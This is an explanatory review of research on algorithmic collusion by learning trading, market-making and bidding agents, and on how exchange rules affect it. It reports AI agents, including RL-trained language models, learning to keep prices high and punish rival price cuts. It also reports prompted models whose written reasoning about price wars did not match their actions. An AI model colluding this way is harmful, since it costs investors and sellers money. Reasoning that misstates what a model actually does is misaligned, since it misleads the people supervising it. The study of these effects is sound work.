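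Tran and Yu's Q-learning agents, trading in a Kyle market without the extra investors, fit this pattern. Between the Nash and cartel levels, their trading intensity fell 86% of the way and their profits rose 46% of the way, yet neither agent reacted when the other deviated. Deviating would have earned an agent an extra 23% of one round's Nash profit. A second group has therefore reproduced over-pruning, but not the price triggers, which need a different market.

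### What the restraint costs other traders

Under both mechanisms, higher agent profits came with less accurate prices and lower liquidity, meaning that a noise order of a given size left the market maker with a larger position. The Kyle benchmarks illustrate the loss of accuracy. If a share priced at $10.00 is really worth $10.10, competing traders push the price to about $10.07 on average, while a cartel pushes it only to $10.05. Anyone who relies on the price, such as a company deciding whether to issue shares, then gets worse information.

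In the low-noise market, each agent earned about 54 per round in the model's units, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Two competing agents would have earned about 49 each, so most of that loss would have occurred without collusion, which added roughly 10. In the high-noise market, the agents again earned about 54 each. Of their combined earnings, 88 came from the investors who ignored news and 20 from noise traders.

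The conditions for price triggers were also extreme. In the low-noise market, the typical noise order was 0.1 units, while the agents' orders averaged roughly 100. Price triggers dominated only while the typical noise order was below about 3 units, and over-pruning was dominant by about 20. Uninformed trading is probably a much bigger share of trading on most exchanges, so over-pruning would be more likely there if real trading agents behaved like these.

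Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion because in each the agents earn more than the Nash profit and any one of them could gain by deviating at the others' expense. But over-pruning involves no threat, so it raises profits above the competitive level without tacit collusion. Critics argue that many other results in this field have the same explanation. Other traders lose money either way, but a rule that makes cheating harder to detect would do nothing about over-pruning.

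In the experiments, every agent also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say in an earlier version of their paper that this similarity helps both mechanisms but isn't essential to either. It could arise in practice if many trading firms built their agents on the same underlying model. An agent trained in a simulator against copies of itself might then learn a strategy that suits its rivals' agents unusually well.

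### Market makers that learn wide spreads

Human market makers have kept spreads wide before. As Han recounts, William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that Nasdaq market makers avoided quotes in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Newspapers covered the finding on May 26 and 27, and several dealers began using odd eighths on the 27th. Brokerage firms later paid about $900 million to settle a lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. According to press reports at the time, dealers had openly harassed colleagues who narrowed the spread, but algorithms that learned to keep spreads wide would leave no such evidence.

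Han's own market makers used Q-learning to choose their spreads, and most had no memory of earlier rounds. Wide spreads could still be their most frequent choice, even when the narrowest spread was the only Nash equilibrium. Han calls this cooperation rather than collusion, because agents without memory can't punish anyone. When the agents chose less randomly and followed their estimates more closely, they favoured the narrowest spread. In a further experiment, agents with memory charged wide spreads more often when they put more weight on the future, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts, even when their choices were less random.

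Cont and Xiong (2023), in *Dynamics of market making algorithms in dealer markets*, used deep reinforcement learning in a more detailed model. A dealer who widens the spread earns more on each trade but attracts fewer customers. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, and the collusive benchmark is a set of spreads at which no dealer could earn more without another earning less. The dealers learned separately, and their spreads settled above the competitive level. Wide spreads can arise with neural networks as well as with simple tables, but spreads alone don't show whether the threat of retaliation is keeping them wide.

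Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo added adverse selection by having Q-learning market makers post prices without knowing whether the next customer is better informed. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, Pastushkov (2024) reports their finding that more exposure to informed traders tended to make pricing more competitive, although one might expect it to make the agents more cautious. If this holds on real exchanges, excess profits should be largest where market makers face the least risk from informed customers, as in much retail trading. The agents in the study kept no record of past prices, so punishment can't explain their profits.

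### From two agents to a hundred

Most of these simulations have two to four agents, but many more firms compete on a busy exchange. In Dou and colleagues' market, the profit index generally fell as the number of agents rose from two to nine. In 2022, Álvaro Cartea and colleagues found that prices became competitive with five or more market makers that learned only which prices had paid well on average. With fewer, prices seemed to stay above competitive levels only if the market makers used identical algorithms and started learning at the same time. The researchers concluded that such outcomes were too unlikely in financial markets to concern regulators.

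Han disagrees and has proved that the narrowest spread need not prevail, even with infinitely many market makers. This may matter less to investors than it seems, because they trade at the best price available. Wide spreads at most firms harm them only if no firm offers a narrow one.

Pastushkov simulated 100 traders in a central market, where anyone can supply liquidity. Each trader decides whether to pay for accurate information about the asset's next payoff and how much of its wealth to invest, from 1% to 100%. The market then sets one price at which demand equals a fixed supply of shares. The traders learn only from the past results of their ten possible strategies and don't know how many rivals they have.

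An example with two traders shows why restraint is profitable. Each has $1,000, and they bid for 100 shares worth $30 each. If both invest everything, the price is $20, and each makes $500 on 50 shares. If both invest only $250, the price is $5, and each makes $1,250 on 50 shares. But if one goes back to investing $1,000, the price is $12.50. That trader gets 80 shares and makes $1,400, while the other makes $350.

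With 100 traders, this temptation should be much harder to resist, since one trader's restraint hardly changes the price. Pastushkov nevertheless found that non-competitive prices often arose, and calls this pseudo-collusion because the traders can't punish each other. Compared with a market where traders ignore their own effect on the price, prices were less accurate when information was cheap but could be more accurate when it was expensive.

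This is a useful warning against assuming that having many traders guarantees competition. However, the seller in Pastushkov's market supplies the same number of shares at any price, which makes low bids unusually rewarding. On a real exchange, the seller could withdraw the shares, and a price far below their value would attract buyers from outside the group.

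## The case that high prices are often not collusion

Sceptics accept that simulated agents often earn more than the Nash profit, but they doubt that the threat of punishment is usually the reason. An agent may have learned badly, through over-pruning or one of several other errors, or it may follow a fixed habit that happens to be profitable.

### How long Q-learning takes to collude

The most detailed critique of the pricing experiments is *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022). It reduces Calvano and colleagues' set-up from 15 prices to two, which makes the learning process much easier to follow. In this smaller market, Q-learning reached collusive strategies very slowly, and often not at all. Many of the high prices came from pairs of strategies that didn't reward cooperation and punish cheating.

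Slow learning matters because the agents are supposed to maximise discounted profit. They value next round's profit at 95% of this round's, so the first 100 rounds account for more than 99% of total discounted profit, but Calvano and colleagues' agents needed at least 400,000 rounds to settle. A firm that discounted profit this way would choose an algorithm that earned more at the start, and den Boer and colleagues found a simple alternative that beat Q-learning. This objection is weaker on a fast exchange, where a firm would barely discount profit from one round to the next.

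The critique also disputes the evidence of punishment. After a forced price cut, prices can fall and recover in the pattern that Calvano and colleagues saw even if the strategies aren't collusive. This may be because the cut puts both agents in a situation they have rarely met, where their tables may hold little more than values left over from early experiments. However, in about half of Calvano and colleagues' main runs, neither agent could have done better. Leftover values are unlikely to explain those runs, so the critique is more convincing about the rest.

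The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* puts more weight on how much the two firms must have in common. Both must commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and list of prices, and start running it at the same moment. That much coordination would itself suggest a cartel agreement. The 2022 version found no reason for alarm, but the 2026 version leaves open whether algorithms that learn to collude by themselves are a threat.

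Experiments with other algorithms support the point about sameness. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024) studied simpler learners that keep no record of rivals' prices and see only what their own price earned. They proved that a large class of these learners ends up at the Nash price or a neighbouring price on the grid. The class consists of those that almost never choose a price whose average profit is clearly worse than another's.

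In their simulations, the main exception among these simple learners was an algorithm called UCB. It adds a bonus to its estimate for any price it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total. Because it uses no randomness, two copies can try the same prices at the same time, so they seldom find out what undercutting would earn. UCB sellers kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves, though the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When Bichler and colleagues mixed UCB with other algorithms, prices quickly fell to the Nash level, which is reassuring only if trading firms use different algorithms.

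### Estimates that go stale

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how Q-learning agents can cooperate even when they have no memory and so can't punish anyone. The two market makers in Han's example can each charge 80 cents or 41 cents. Each keeps one estimate of what it earns at 80 cents and another of what it earns at 41 cents.

While both agents charge 80 cents, each earns 40 cents, so each agent's estimate for 80 is about 40. Occasionally one tries 41 and earns 41. Its estimate for 41 eventually rises above 40, and it switches to that price. The other loses all its customers and soon switches too. Both now earn 20.5 cents, and their estimates for 41 fall.

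But they now rarely try 80, so their estimates of what it earns stay high. Those estimates are out of date because they come from when the other market maker was also charging 80. Before long, 80 looks better to both agents. If they return to it at about the same time, they earn 40 again, which seems to confirm the old estimates.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The two agents experiment independently, but each one's profit depends on what both do, so their errors become correlated. They cooperate most of the time, with occasional periods of competition. The result depends on the details of the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues cite another study of a similar game in which agents that experimented at random never learned to cooperate.

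John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), they traced high prices to Q-learning updating only the estimate for the action it has just taken. When they instead let agents update every estimate in every round, using what each price would have earned, prices became competitive, as den Boer and colleagues recount.

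In the market makers' example, if the rival charges 41, the agent records that 80 would have earned nothing. If the rival charges 80, it records that 41 would have earned a cent more than 80. The agent's estimate for 80 therefore stays up to date, and 41 looks better in every round. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that coupling disappears when an algorithm updates all its estimates at the same speed.

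Tran and Yu found that the same change works in the Kyle market. Their Q-learning traders had been trading almost as little as a cartel, and the change raised their trading to slightly above the Nash level. They also ran a Q-learning agent with no rival. When it ignored future profit and learned at the rate used in their other tests, it traded about a third less than it should have. An agent alone in the market can't be colluding, so the learning method must have caused the shortfall.

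Agents can also end up with high prices because they experiment too little. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that in a class of pricing games, Q-learners without memory should reach the Nash equilibrium if they explore enough. But this can take an extremely long time, which grows faster than exponentially as agents put more weight on the future. Programmers usually make agents experiment less over time, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which high prices then become permanent, because the agents never again try anything that would disturb them. Whether a simulation ends with high prices may therefore depend on when its designer makes the agents stop experimenting.

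### High prices without threats

High prices can have causes other than punishment and bad learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2025) proves that prices can come close to the monopoly level even if neither seller's strategy contains a threat. One seller deploys a standard learning algorithm, and the other then looks for the most profitable way to price against it. The second seller is optimising, so the high prices aren't simply its mistake. A ban on algorithms that punish rivals wouldn't prevent this.

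*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) shows how a shared interest in high asset prices can have a similar effect. In its model, a market maker decides how far each purchase raises the price and how far each sale lowers it, and a trader decides how much to buy or sell. Both already own shares and measure their wealth at the current market price.

The market maker expects no profit from the trades themselves, because each takes place at the price expected in the next round. A player's expected gain is the expected price rise multiplied by the number of shares the player holds. Both players therefore gain if purchases raise the price by more than sales lower it. Suppose the trader is equally likely to buy or sell each round, and each purchase raises the price by 2% while each sale lowers it by 1%. The price then rises by about 0.5% a round relative to where news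 alone would have taken it. After 100 rounds, it would typically be more than 60% too high.

Foscari and colleagues proved that agents reach this kind of behaviour if they keep adjusting their settings in whichever direction raises their expected wealth. The result is a useful warning about rewarding trading agents for paper gains. It is much less informative about real exchanges, because nobody in the model can sell short and no outside trader steps in when shares are overpriced. The model's benchmark is also a price path with no price impact, so the overpricing isn't comparable with profits above the Nash level.

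### Cloning a market to look for punishment

Stale estimates, poor exploration and real punishment can all produce high profits. Tran and Yu's October 2026 paper offers the most direct way to tell these causes apart, applying four checks to agents in the Kyle market and in Calvano and colleagues' pricing game.

In their main check, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including every agent's memory and all future random draws. They force an agent in one copy to deviate for a single round, then let both copies continue. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced seller cuts its price to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of that copy but 1.81 in the other, it has matched the full cut, and its response is 1.

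In the pricing game, a seller who cares only about current profit would still follow part of a rival's price cut, typically 30 to 45% of it, so a response above zero doesn't prove punishment. Tran and Yu look for a bigger response than that and check whether the deviation lost money. In the trading market, a rival that doesn't punish wouldn't react at all, so any clear response is suspicious.

Placebos are agents that can't collude, such as a lone trader or an agent that values only the current round. If they reach the same outcome, collusion isn't needed to explain it. Another check is to multiply all prices by ten or change the amount of noise trading. Agents that had found an equilibrium, whether competitive or collusive, would rescale their prices or orders to match, while agents following a fixed rule would not.

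Finally, Tran and Yu told some language models to punish deviations, to check that the method would detect the punishment. It did when the traders could see each other's orders. When they could see only the total order flow, noise kept setting off punishment by mistake, and the response to a real deviation was too weak to detect. This suggests that punishment would be hard to carry out on an anonymous exchange, even for agents told to do it.

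### What the agents had learned

Tran and Yu confirmed that Q-learners punish deviations in the pricing game. In the trading market, Q-learners responded to deviations only when there was very little noise trading, and then too weakly to make deviation unprofitable. With more noise trading, agents that ignored the future, and so had no reason to avoid punishment, held back even more than agents that considered it.

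Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mostly one with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, this model charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival. What it learned depended on the opponent it trained against. The table shows typical results from pairing each trained model with a copy of itself, with the Q-learners in the first row for comparison.

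| Agent in the pricing game | Profit index (0 = Nash, 1 = monopoly) | Rival's response to a price cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Language model trained against copies of itself | 0.10 | 0.00 | No, since prices were already near the Nash level |
| Language model trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Language model trained against a rival that cheated | 0.96 | 1.00 | No in four of nine runs |

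The model that trained against copies of itself learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.47. This was a fixed number that suited only that market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the Nash markup rose to 4.73, but the model still added about 0.50, and its profit fell to about a tenth of the Nash level.

A fixed rule can also look like collusion. In the Kyle market, models trained against copies of themselves sometimes learned to order a number of units equal to the asset value given in their prompt. With plenty of noise trading, this earned about 15% more than the Nash profit, as much as a cartel would earn. But the models placed the same order when there was no other informed trader to collude with. In a market with half as much noise, a model following the same rule traded much more aggressively than it would at the Nash equilibrium.

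Training against a rival that copied its prices one round later taught the model that undercutting was unprofitable. The model learned to keep its price high, but it never learned to respond to a price cut because the rival never cut first. Two models trained this way therefore both charged high prices, though neither would have responded if the other had undercut it.

The cheating rival cut its price by 10 to 25% in about half the rounds. A price war, with prices well below the Nash level, would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds and earned about 5% more than the best alternative. The model never learned to start a price war because it almost never tried one. Instead, it learned to match the rival's last price, which brought immediate profit. Q-learners, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience.

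Matching price cuts was enough to support a cartel when the model played against a copy of itself. If one copy cut its price by 10%, the other followed, and the cut lost money in four of nine runs, although only narrowly in two of them. Cuts of 5% or less were usually profitable, and in two other runs the copies' prices collapsed. This punishment is fragile, but it should worry sceptics because two firms that installed the model could end up enforcing high prices against each other, even though it had trained only to make money from a cheater.

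Language models that received instructions but no training rarely punished other traders. In 140 tests of traders that hadn't been told to punish, only two showed a significant response, about as many as chance would produce. Most models without a reasoning step sent nearly the same orders whether noise trading was light or heavy, so they looked extremely competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in the other.

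Of the nine prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars without starting one, so a supervisor who read their reasoning could have wrongly concluded that they had.

Most of the models trained for these tests were very small, and each design had only a few runs. A forced deviation that lasts one round would also miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. The results are therefore stronger evidence that collusion can't be identified from profits than that more capable agents won't collude.

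### Market makers that learn to compete

Some learning agents reach competitive prices in financial markets. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (Onger and Foscari, 2026) studies market makers that quote buying and selling prices to a trader who knows what the asset is worth. The trader buys if the value is above the midpoint of the best quotes and sells if it is below. At the Nash equilibrium, the market makers expect to break even.

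Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth any amount between $9.90 and $10.10. If the midpoint is $10.00, the trader buys only when the share is worth more than that, and its average value in those cases is $10.05. Market makers therefore sell at $10.05 and, by the same reasoning, buy at $9.95. The spread is ten cents even though nobody is colluding.

Onger and Foscari proved that learning agents with no "internal regret" in the long run approach this benchmark, on average over time, as the tick size shrinks. Having no internal regret means that an agent couldn't have earned more on average by replacing any one of its quotes with another every time it used that quote. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't guarantee that agents will meet this condition. In simulations with two market makers, quotes moved towards the competitive level as the tick shrank, but spreads stayed above that level when the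 tick was fixed and large.

In the model, if the range of possible values doubles, to between $9.80 and $10.20, the competitive spread also doubles, to 20 cents. All market makers widen their quotes together, which is the kind of pattern some tests for collusion are designed to detect. A supervisor using a test that doesn't allow for volatility could accuse firms that are competing properly.

### Why the cause matters to an exchange

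If agents keep profits high by punishing deviations, an exchange can try to make deviations harder to notice, perhaps by publishing less about each trade or publishing it later. But if profits are high because the agents are relying on outdated estimates, they may need more information to work out what other orders would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that enough feedback of this kind restores competition in the auctions they studied. The same data could also help a cartel detect deviations, so an exchange that misread the cause could make the problem worse.

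Neither change would do much about an agent that charges a fixed markup, because it ignores its rivals. The best remedy for that is probably easier entry, since a new market maker could undercut the agent and keep the customers. If existing agents matched every cut, a newcomer would have little to gain.

Finding the cause of high prices would take more than market data. In Tran and Yu's pricing game, models trained against the copier and models trained against the cheater charged the same high prices in almost every round, and only the forced price cut distinguished them. An exchange can't clone a live market with every firm's agent in it, so it would need firms to submit their agents for testing in a replica. It could instead compare deviations across similar markets, but the results would be less precise.

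A common reply is that customers pay the same whether or not high prices result from collusion. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues, whom Bichler and colleagues quote, argue that the harm comes from the prices themselves, whatever strategy or learning algorithm produced them. They are right about the harm. An investor who pays too wide a spread loses the same amount even if the spread was an accident, and an exchange needn't prove collusion before it tries to reduce the spread.

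The cause affects how long the harm is likely to last. A firm whose agent over-prunes could profit from installing a better one, since its rival wouldn't retaliate. Competition could then return without any change in the rules. In a cartel with effective punishment, the firm would lose money by making that switch. But firms may be slow to replace an agent that already earns more than the competitive profit, and Xu and Zhao's results suggest that the agents could take far too long to correct themselves.

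## Do pricing rules, price steps and disclosure affect collusion?

Rules meant to stop speed races also change how an exchange sets prices and what traders learn from each trade. Either change could affect how easily agents avoid competing. Suppose Ben's outdated offer to sell at $10.02 is waiting in a batch auction. The share is now worth $10.04, and two snipers bid for it, one at $10.04 and the other at $10.03. Any price from $10.03 to $10.04 would clear the market, so the exchange needs a rule for choosing one. The winner pays its own bid if the exchange picks $10.04, as in a first-price auction, or the highest losing bid if it picks $10.03, as in a second-price auction. In standard theory the choice hardly matters to Ben, because both snipers bid close to the share's value under either rule, but it can matter a great deal when the bidders are simple learning agents.

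### When winners pay their own bid

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning agents bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. The agents could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and had no memory of earlier auctions. In both first-price and second-price auctions, the agents would bid 0.95 at the Nash equilibrium. After a million second-price auctions, they had reached that equilibrium and the seller earned 0.95 per auction. In first-price auctions, the seller earned only 0.24 on average.

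The difference comes from what an agent learns when it outbids its rival. Suppose both have been bidding 0.30, and one tries a higher bid while the other stays at 0.30.

| New bid | Profit if the winner pays its own bid | Profit if the winner pays the losing bid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (a tie, won half the time) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In a first-price auction, the agent learns to outbid its rival by a single price step, so it settles on 0.35. Its rival loses every time and tries other bids until it also arrives at 0.35. Each then earns 0.325, a little less than before, but their old estimates of the payoff from bidding 0.30 are still high. If both drift back to 0.30 at about the same time, the low bids return. This is the same kind of error as the stale estimates that kept prices high in Han's market-making example.

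In a second-price auction, every winning bid earns the same, so the winner has no incentive to lower its bid towards 0.35. It might settle on 0.80, and its rival must then bid at least that much to win anything. Bids keep rising until both agents reach 0.95.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested two other explanations. The first was that second-price auctions are easier to learn, because bidding the highest amount below the item's value is never worse than any other bid. But the agents still competed fully when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, which removes this property, as long as nearly all the weight was on the losing bid. The second was that first-price bidders rarely find a profitable deviation by chance. The results hardly changed, though, when the agents could experiment only with neighboring bids, which makes such deviations equally easy to find under both rules.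 When a change to the agents' experiments pushed them towards low bids, bids stayed low even in second-price auctions, as the main explanation predicts.

Increasing the number of bidders to three made first-price auctions more competitive when the agents put a weight of 0.99 on the next auction, but low bids returned at 0.999. The higher weight is probably more realistic for a fast exchange, where the next auction is a fraction of a second away.

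A continuous order book resembles a first-price auction, because a market maker whose quote attracts an order trades at that quote. A batch auction gives everyone the same price, so most traders don't set the price they pay. Batching might therefore weaken this route to high profits, depending on how the exchange chooses among the possible clearing prices. The second-price rule means choosing the lowest price when buyers compete for Ben's share but the highest when market makers compete to sell to an investor, so no fixed choice suits both cases. The midpoint treats both sides alike, but it corresponds to one of the weighted averages that Banchio and Skrzypacz tested, and with weights in the middle of their range, the agents sometimes competed and sometimes didn't.

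Agents with memory could also reverse the ranking. Suppose two bidders take turns to win, and punish any departure by bidding 0.95 forever. In a second-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only the other's bid of 0.05. The other bidder gains almost nothing by cheating, because it would have to pay 0.95 to win. On Banchio and Skrzypacz's price grid, this scheme works if the bidders put a weight of about 3% or more on the next auction. In a first-price auction, the threshold is about 63%, because a winner that bids high to protect its turn has to pay that high bid. The second-price rule therefore works well against agents that stumble into low bids, but poorly against agents that learn to take turns.

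### Bidders with a budget to manage

The agents in these simulations also differ from the bidding programs that dominate online advertising, which are mostly designed to spread a budget over many auctions. A typical program divides what an advertisement is worth by a number that rises when the advertiser is spending too quickly. If the advertisement is worth $2 and the number is 1.25, the program bids $1.60.

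Rawat (2026) compared these pacing programs with two kinds of learner, Q-learning agents and contextual bandits, in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*. Contextual bandits use the information at hand to estimate what each bid will earn, and ignore later auctions. Rawat varied the auction rule, the number of bidders and the algorithms' settings together over hundreds of trials, then measured how much each changed the seller's revenue.

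| Bidders | Rule that earned the seller more | Effect of more bidders on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, item always worth the same | Neither | About 11% |
| Q-learning, values that vary | Second-price, slightly | About 12% |
| Contextual bandits | Second-price | Up to about 29% |
| Budget pacing | First-price | 18% to 27% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with a gap of 0.95 to 0.24. Rawat's result averages over many settings, including agents that update their estimates for every bid at once, and each trial had at most 100,000 auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz held most settings fixed and ran ten times as many auctions. The gap is probably real for their agents but not a general property of Q-learning. Adding bidders had a more consistent effect, raising revenue with every type of algorithm.

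Rawat does not explain why the ranking reverses with pacing. One likely reason is that a pacing program lowers its bids only to make the budget last, not to find the smallest bid that would win, so a seller who charges winners their full bid collects more.

Few trading firms bid from a fixed daily budget. The closest equivalent on an exchange is a program that spreads a large order over the day and slows down when it gets ahead of schedule. Such a program could hold back in a way that looks like collusion. Rawat warns that if a regulator saw low bids from pacing programs, blamed collusion and imposed second-price auctions, the usual remedy, the seller's revenue would fall further.

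### Telling losers what would have won

When Google moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their first-price bidders the same information, and bids rose to around 0.90. The information kept the agents' old estimates up to date, as happened with the market makers that updated every estimate at once.

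A batch auction provides much of this information without any special rule. Once the exchange publishes the clearing price, a small trader whose order failed knows what it should have bid. A large trader would also need to know how much others wanted to buy and sell at nearby prices, because its own order would have moved the price. But publishing this information doesn't help if agents keep updating only their estimate for the bid they made.

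Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that disclosure could still help agents collude if firms switched to agents that remember recent bids. Agents need even less information to take turns winning, because each only has to know who won. Two bidders can work that out from their own results, but a larger group on an anonymous exchange can't. This is a good reason to publish prices and total quantities without traders' names.

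Colluding firms benefit from knowing how much each of them sold. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) describes a cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, whose members first tried to hold the market price at a target. When the price fell, they accused one another of overselling but couldn't prove who had done it. They then had a trade association collect each company's output every month, and agreed that any company that sold too much would buy from the others. An exchange that published each firm's trading volume would give colluding firms the same kind of information without their having to collect it.

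Adding noise to shared market data is another possible defense. Rawat cites a 2025 model by Zhang in which a measured amount of noise disrupts coordination while leaving the data useful to each firm. The right amount would be hard to choose on an exchange.

### One price for everyone in an electricity market

Electricity markets have used single-price auctions for decades, and a few generators often supply most of the power. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated a small grid with four generating companies. Each company's agent chose how steeply its asking price rose with output. The grid operator then bought power as cheaply as it could and paid every generator at a given location the same price. The agents used deep reinforcement learning. They remembered their own bids and profits and the prices at every location, but couldn't see their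 rivals' bids.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained the agents in 18 markets that differed in demand, how much the companies' costs varied, and whether the power lines could fill up. Prices were only modestly above cost when the lines had plenty of room. When the lines filled up, markups were much higher, especially with high demand and similar costs. A full line stops distant generators from competing, so a local one can charge more without cooperating with anyone.

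Three of the markets with limited lines looked suspicious enough to examine for tacit collusion. The tests asked whether:

- rivals cut their prices after one company began to undercut them, and then raised them again
- this response vanished when the agents had almost no memory and cared little about the future
- undercutting paid at first but left the companies worse off once everyone joined in

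Two markets with low demand met all three conditions. In one, all three rivals punished the company that undercut. In the other, two did so while the third kept its price high and let them bear the cost. The remaining market, with medium demand, met none of the conditions. Its high prices probably came from the shortage of line capacity, so the highest markups were not the best sign of collusion.

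Collusion did not fully explain the markup in the low-demand markets either. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected short-sighted agents without memory to ask for less. The punishment disappeared with these agents, but their asking prices didn't fall consistently, so much of the markup would apparently have existed without punishment.

These results show that clearing the market at one price doesn't rule out punishment. They can't show whether it makes punishment more or less likely, because the study has no comparison market in which each generator receives its own asking price. The conditions also favored coordination. Demand and costs never changed, so any movement in prices came from a company's bid. During training, part of each agent's learning system could use information about the whole market, which real competitors wouldn't share. The benchmark was bids equal to cost, which can be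 well below Nash equilibrium bids when there are only four sellers.

The closest equivalent on an exchange to a power line at full capacity is a thinly traded share in which large orders can't be completely filled without one particular market maker. A single-price auction won't create competition in such a share.

### The size of the price step

A large tick can keep spreads wide because it makes undercutting expensive. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022), Cartea, Chang and Penalva model two market makers that have no costs and choose how much to charge above the midpoint. Slower competitors will sell at 2 cents above it, so neither can charge more than that. The cheaper quote usually wins the next order, but random delays sometimes let the dearer one win. If the two charge *a* and *b*, the one charging *a* wins with probability

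e^(−μ*a*) / (e^(−μ*a*) + e^(−μ*b*))

where μ is higher when the best price is more certain to win. Suppose μ is 2 per cent charged. If both market makers charge 2 cents, each wins half the orders and earns 1 cent per order on average. With a one-cent tick, the smallest possible undercut is to charge 1 cent. That wins 88% of orders but earns only 0.88 cents, so neither market maker wants to do it. With a tick of a tenth of a cent, charging 1.9 cents wins 55% of orders and earns 1.04 cents, so the wide spread unravels.

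| Tick size | Charges that are Nash equilibria |
|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 cent or 2 cents |
| 0.5 cents | 1 cent or 1.5 cents |
| 0.1 cents | 1 cent or 1.1 cents |

If market makers could quote any price, they would charge 1 cent. A smaller tick limits how far above that their charge can settle. Cartea and colleagues describe settling on the wider charge as tacit collusion, but neither market maker has to threaten the other, because undercutting isn't profitable even once. Under the stricter definition of collusion, the problem is a badly chosen tick that rewards wide spreads, which is easier to fix than a cartel.

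How much a smaller tick helps depends on the algorithm. Cartea and colleagues measured profits above the Nash level as a share of the gap between Nash and monopoly profits. For learners that directly adjust how often they use each quote, this share fell from 20–30% to about zero as the tick shrank. For Q-learning, it fell only from 30–40% to 20–30%. Q-learning agents often got stuck with one charging 2 cents and the other 1 cent. The agent charging 2 cents earned 0.24 cents per order and could have doubled that by matching its rival's price, but it had stopped testing that price.

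Smaller ticks also give the agents more prices to try, so they take longer to learn. If the agents update their quotes every millisecond, the simpler learners need about 33 minutes to settle with the largest tick in the table and about eight and a half trading days with the smallest. In the meantime, investors overpay if the agents start with wide spreads and gradually narrow them, but benefit if the agents start with spreads that are too narrow. On a real exchange, conditions could change several times before the agents finish learning.

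Evidence from live markets supports smaller ticks where the old tick was keeping spreads wide. In 2009, new European trading venues offered smaller ticks than the established exchanges. In *Tick Size Wars*, Foley, Meling and Ødegaard (2023) found that these venues immediately won business, trading costs fell, and the total quantity on offer rose. The gains were greatest in shares whose spreads had been stuck near the one-tick minimum. This doesn't show that anyone had been colluding, since a large tick also prevents honest competitors from offering a better price.

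*Tick Size, Trading Strategies, and Market Quality* presents a model in which small ticks lead traders to stop posting orders in thinly traded shares, because others can easily step ahead of them with a slightly better price. Tick reductions in Japan and the United States gave some support to this prediction.

A smaller tick may also help snipers. *What Makes HFTs Tick?* (Chaboud, Dao and colleagues, 2024) studied a currency market that reduced its tick and later raised it again. After the reduction, high-frequency firms traded much more against other people's quotes, often at the expense of slower traders. Prices on a finer grid move more often, and each small move gives fast firms a signal they can act on first. An exchange that shrinks the tick to encourage competition between market makers could therefore expose them to more adverse selection.

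Batching could ease this conflict, because slower traders would have time to cancel after most of the extra signals. A small tick also makes it easier for snipers to outbid each other for any quote that still goes stale. No study has yet tested batching and a small tick together with learning agents.

### How often rivals act and what they see

A cartel is safer when its members can see each other's actions and react quickly, because anyone who cheats has less time to profit. In an experiment by Friedman and Oprea, pairs of people played a one-minute game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The median rate of cooperation was as high as 90% when they saw each other's choices and could respond almost continuously, but close to zero when they could choose only once.

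Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that fast reactions can instead destroy cooperation when players see only noisy evidence. Sannikov and Skrzypacz extended the argument to two firms that choose how much to sell and see only the market price, which depends on their total sales and on noise. Informed traders in the Kyle market are in a similar position.

Suppose one firm cheats for a whole second, which moves the price by twice as much as noise typically does. If the firms start a price war whenever the price moves that far, they catch the cheat half the time and raise a false alarm 2.3% of the time. Now suppose they act a hundred times a second. In each hundredth of a second, cheating moves the price a hundredth as much as before, but typical noise is still a tenth as large. With a trigger that has the same 2.3% rate of false alarms, the firms would catch a cheat only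 3.6% of the time and start more than two price wars a second by mistake. A stricter trigger would reduce the false alarms but miss nearly all the cheating.

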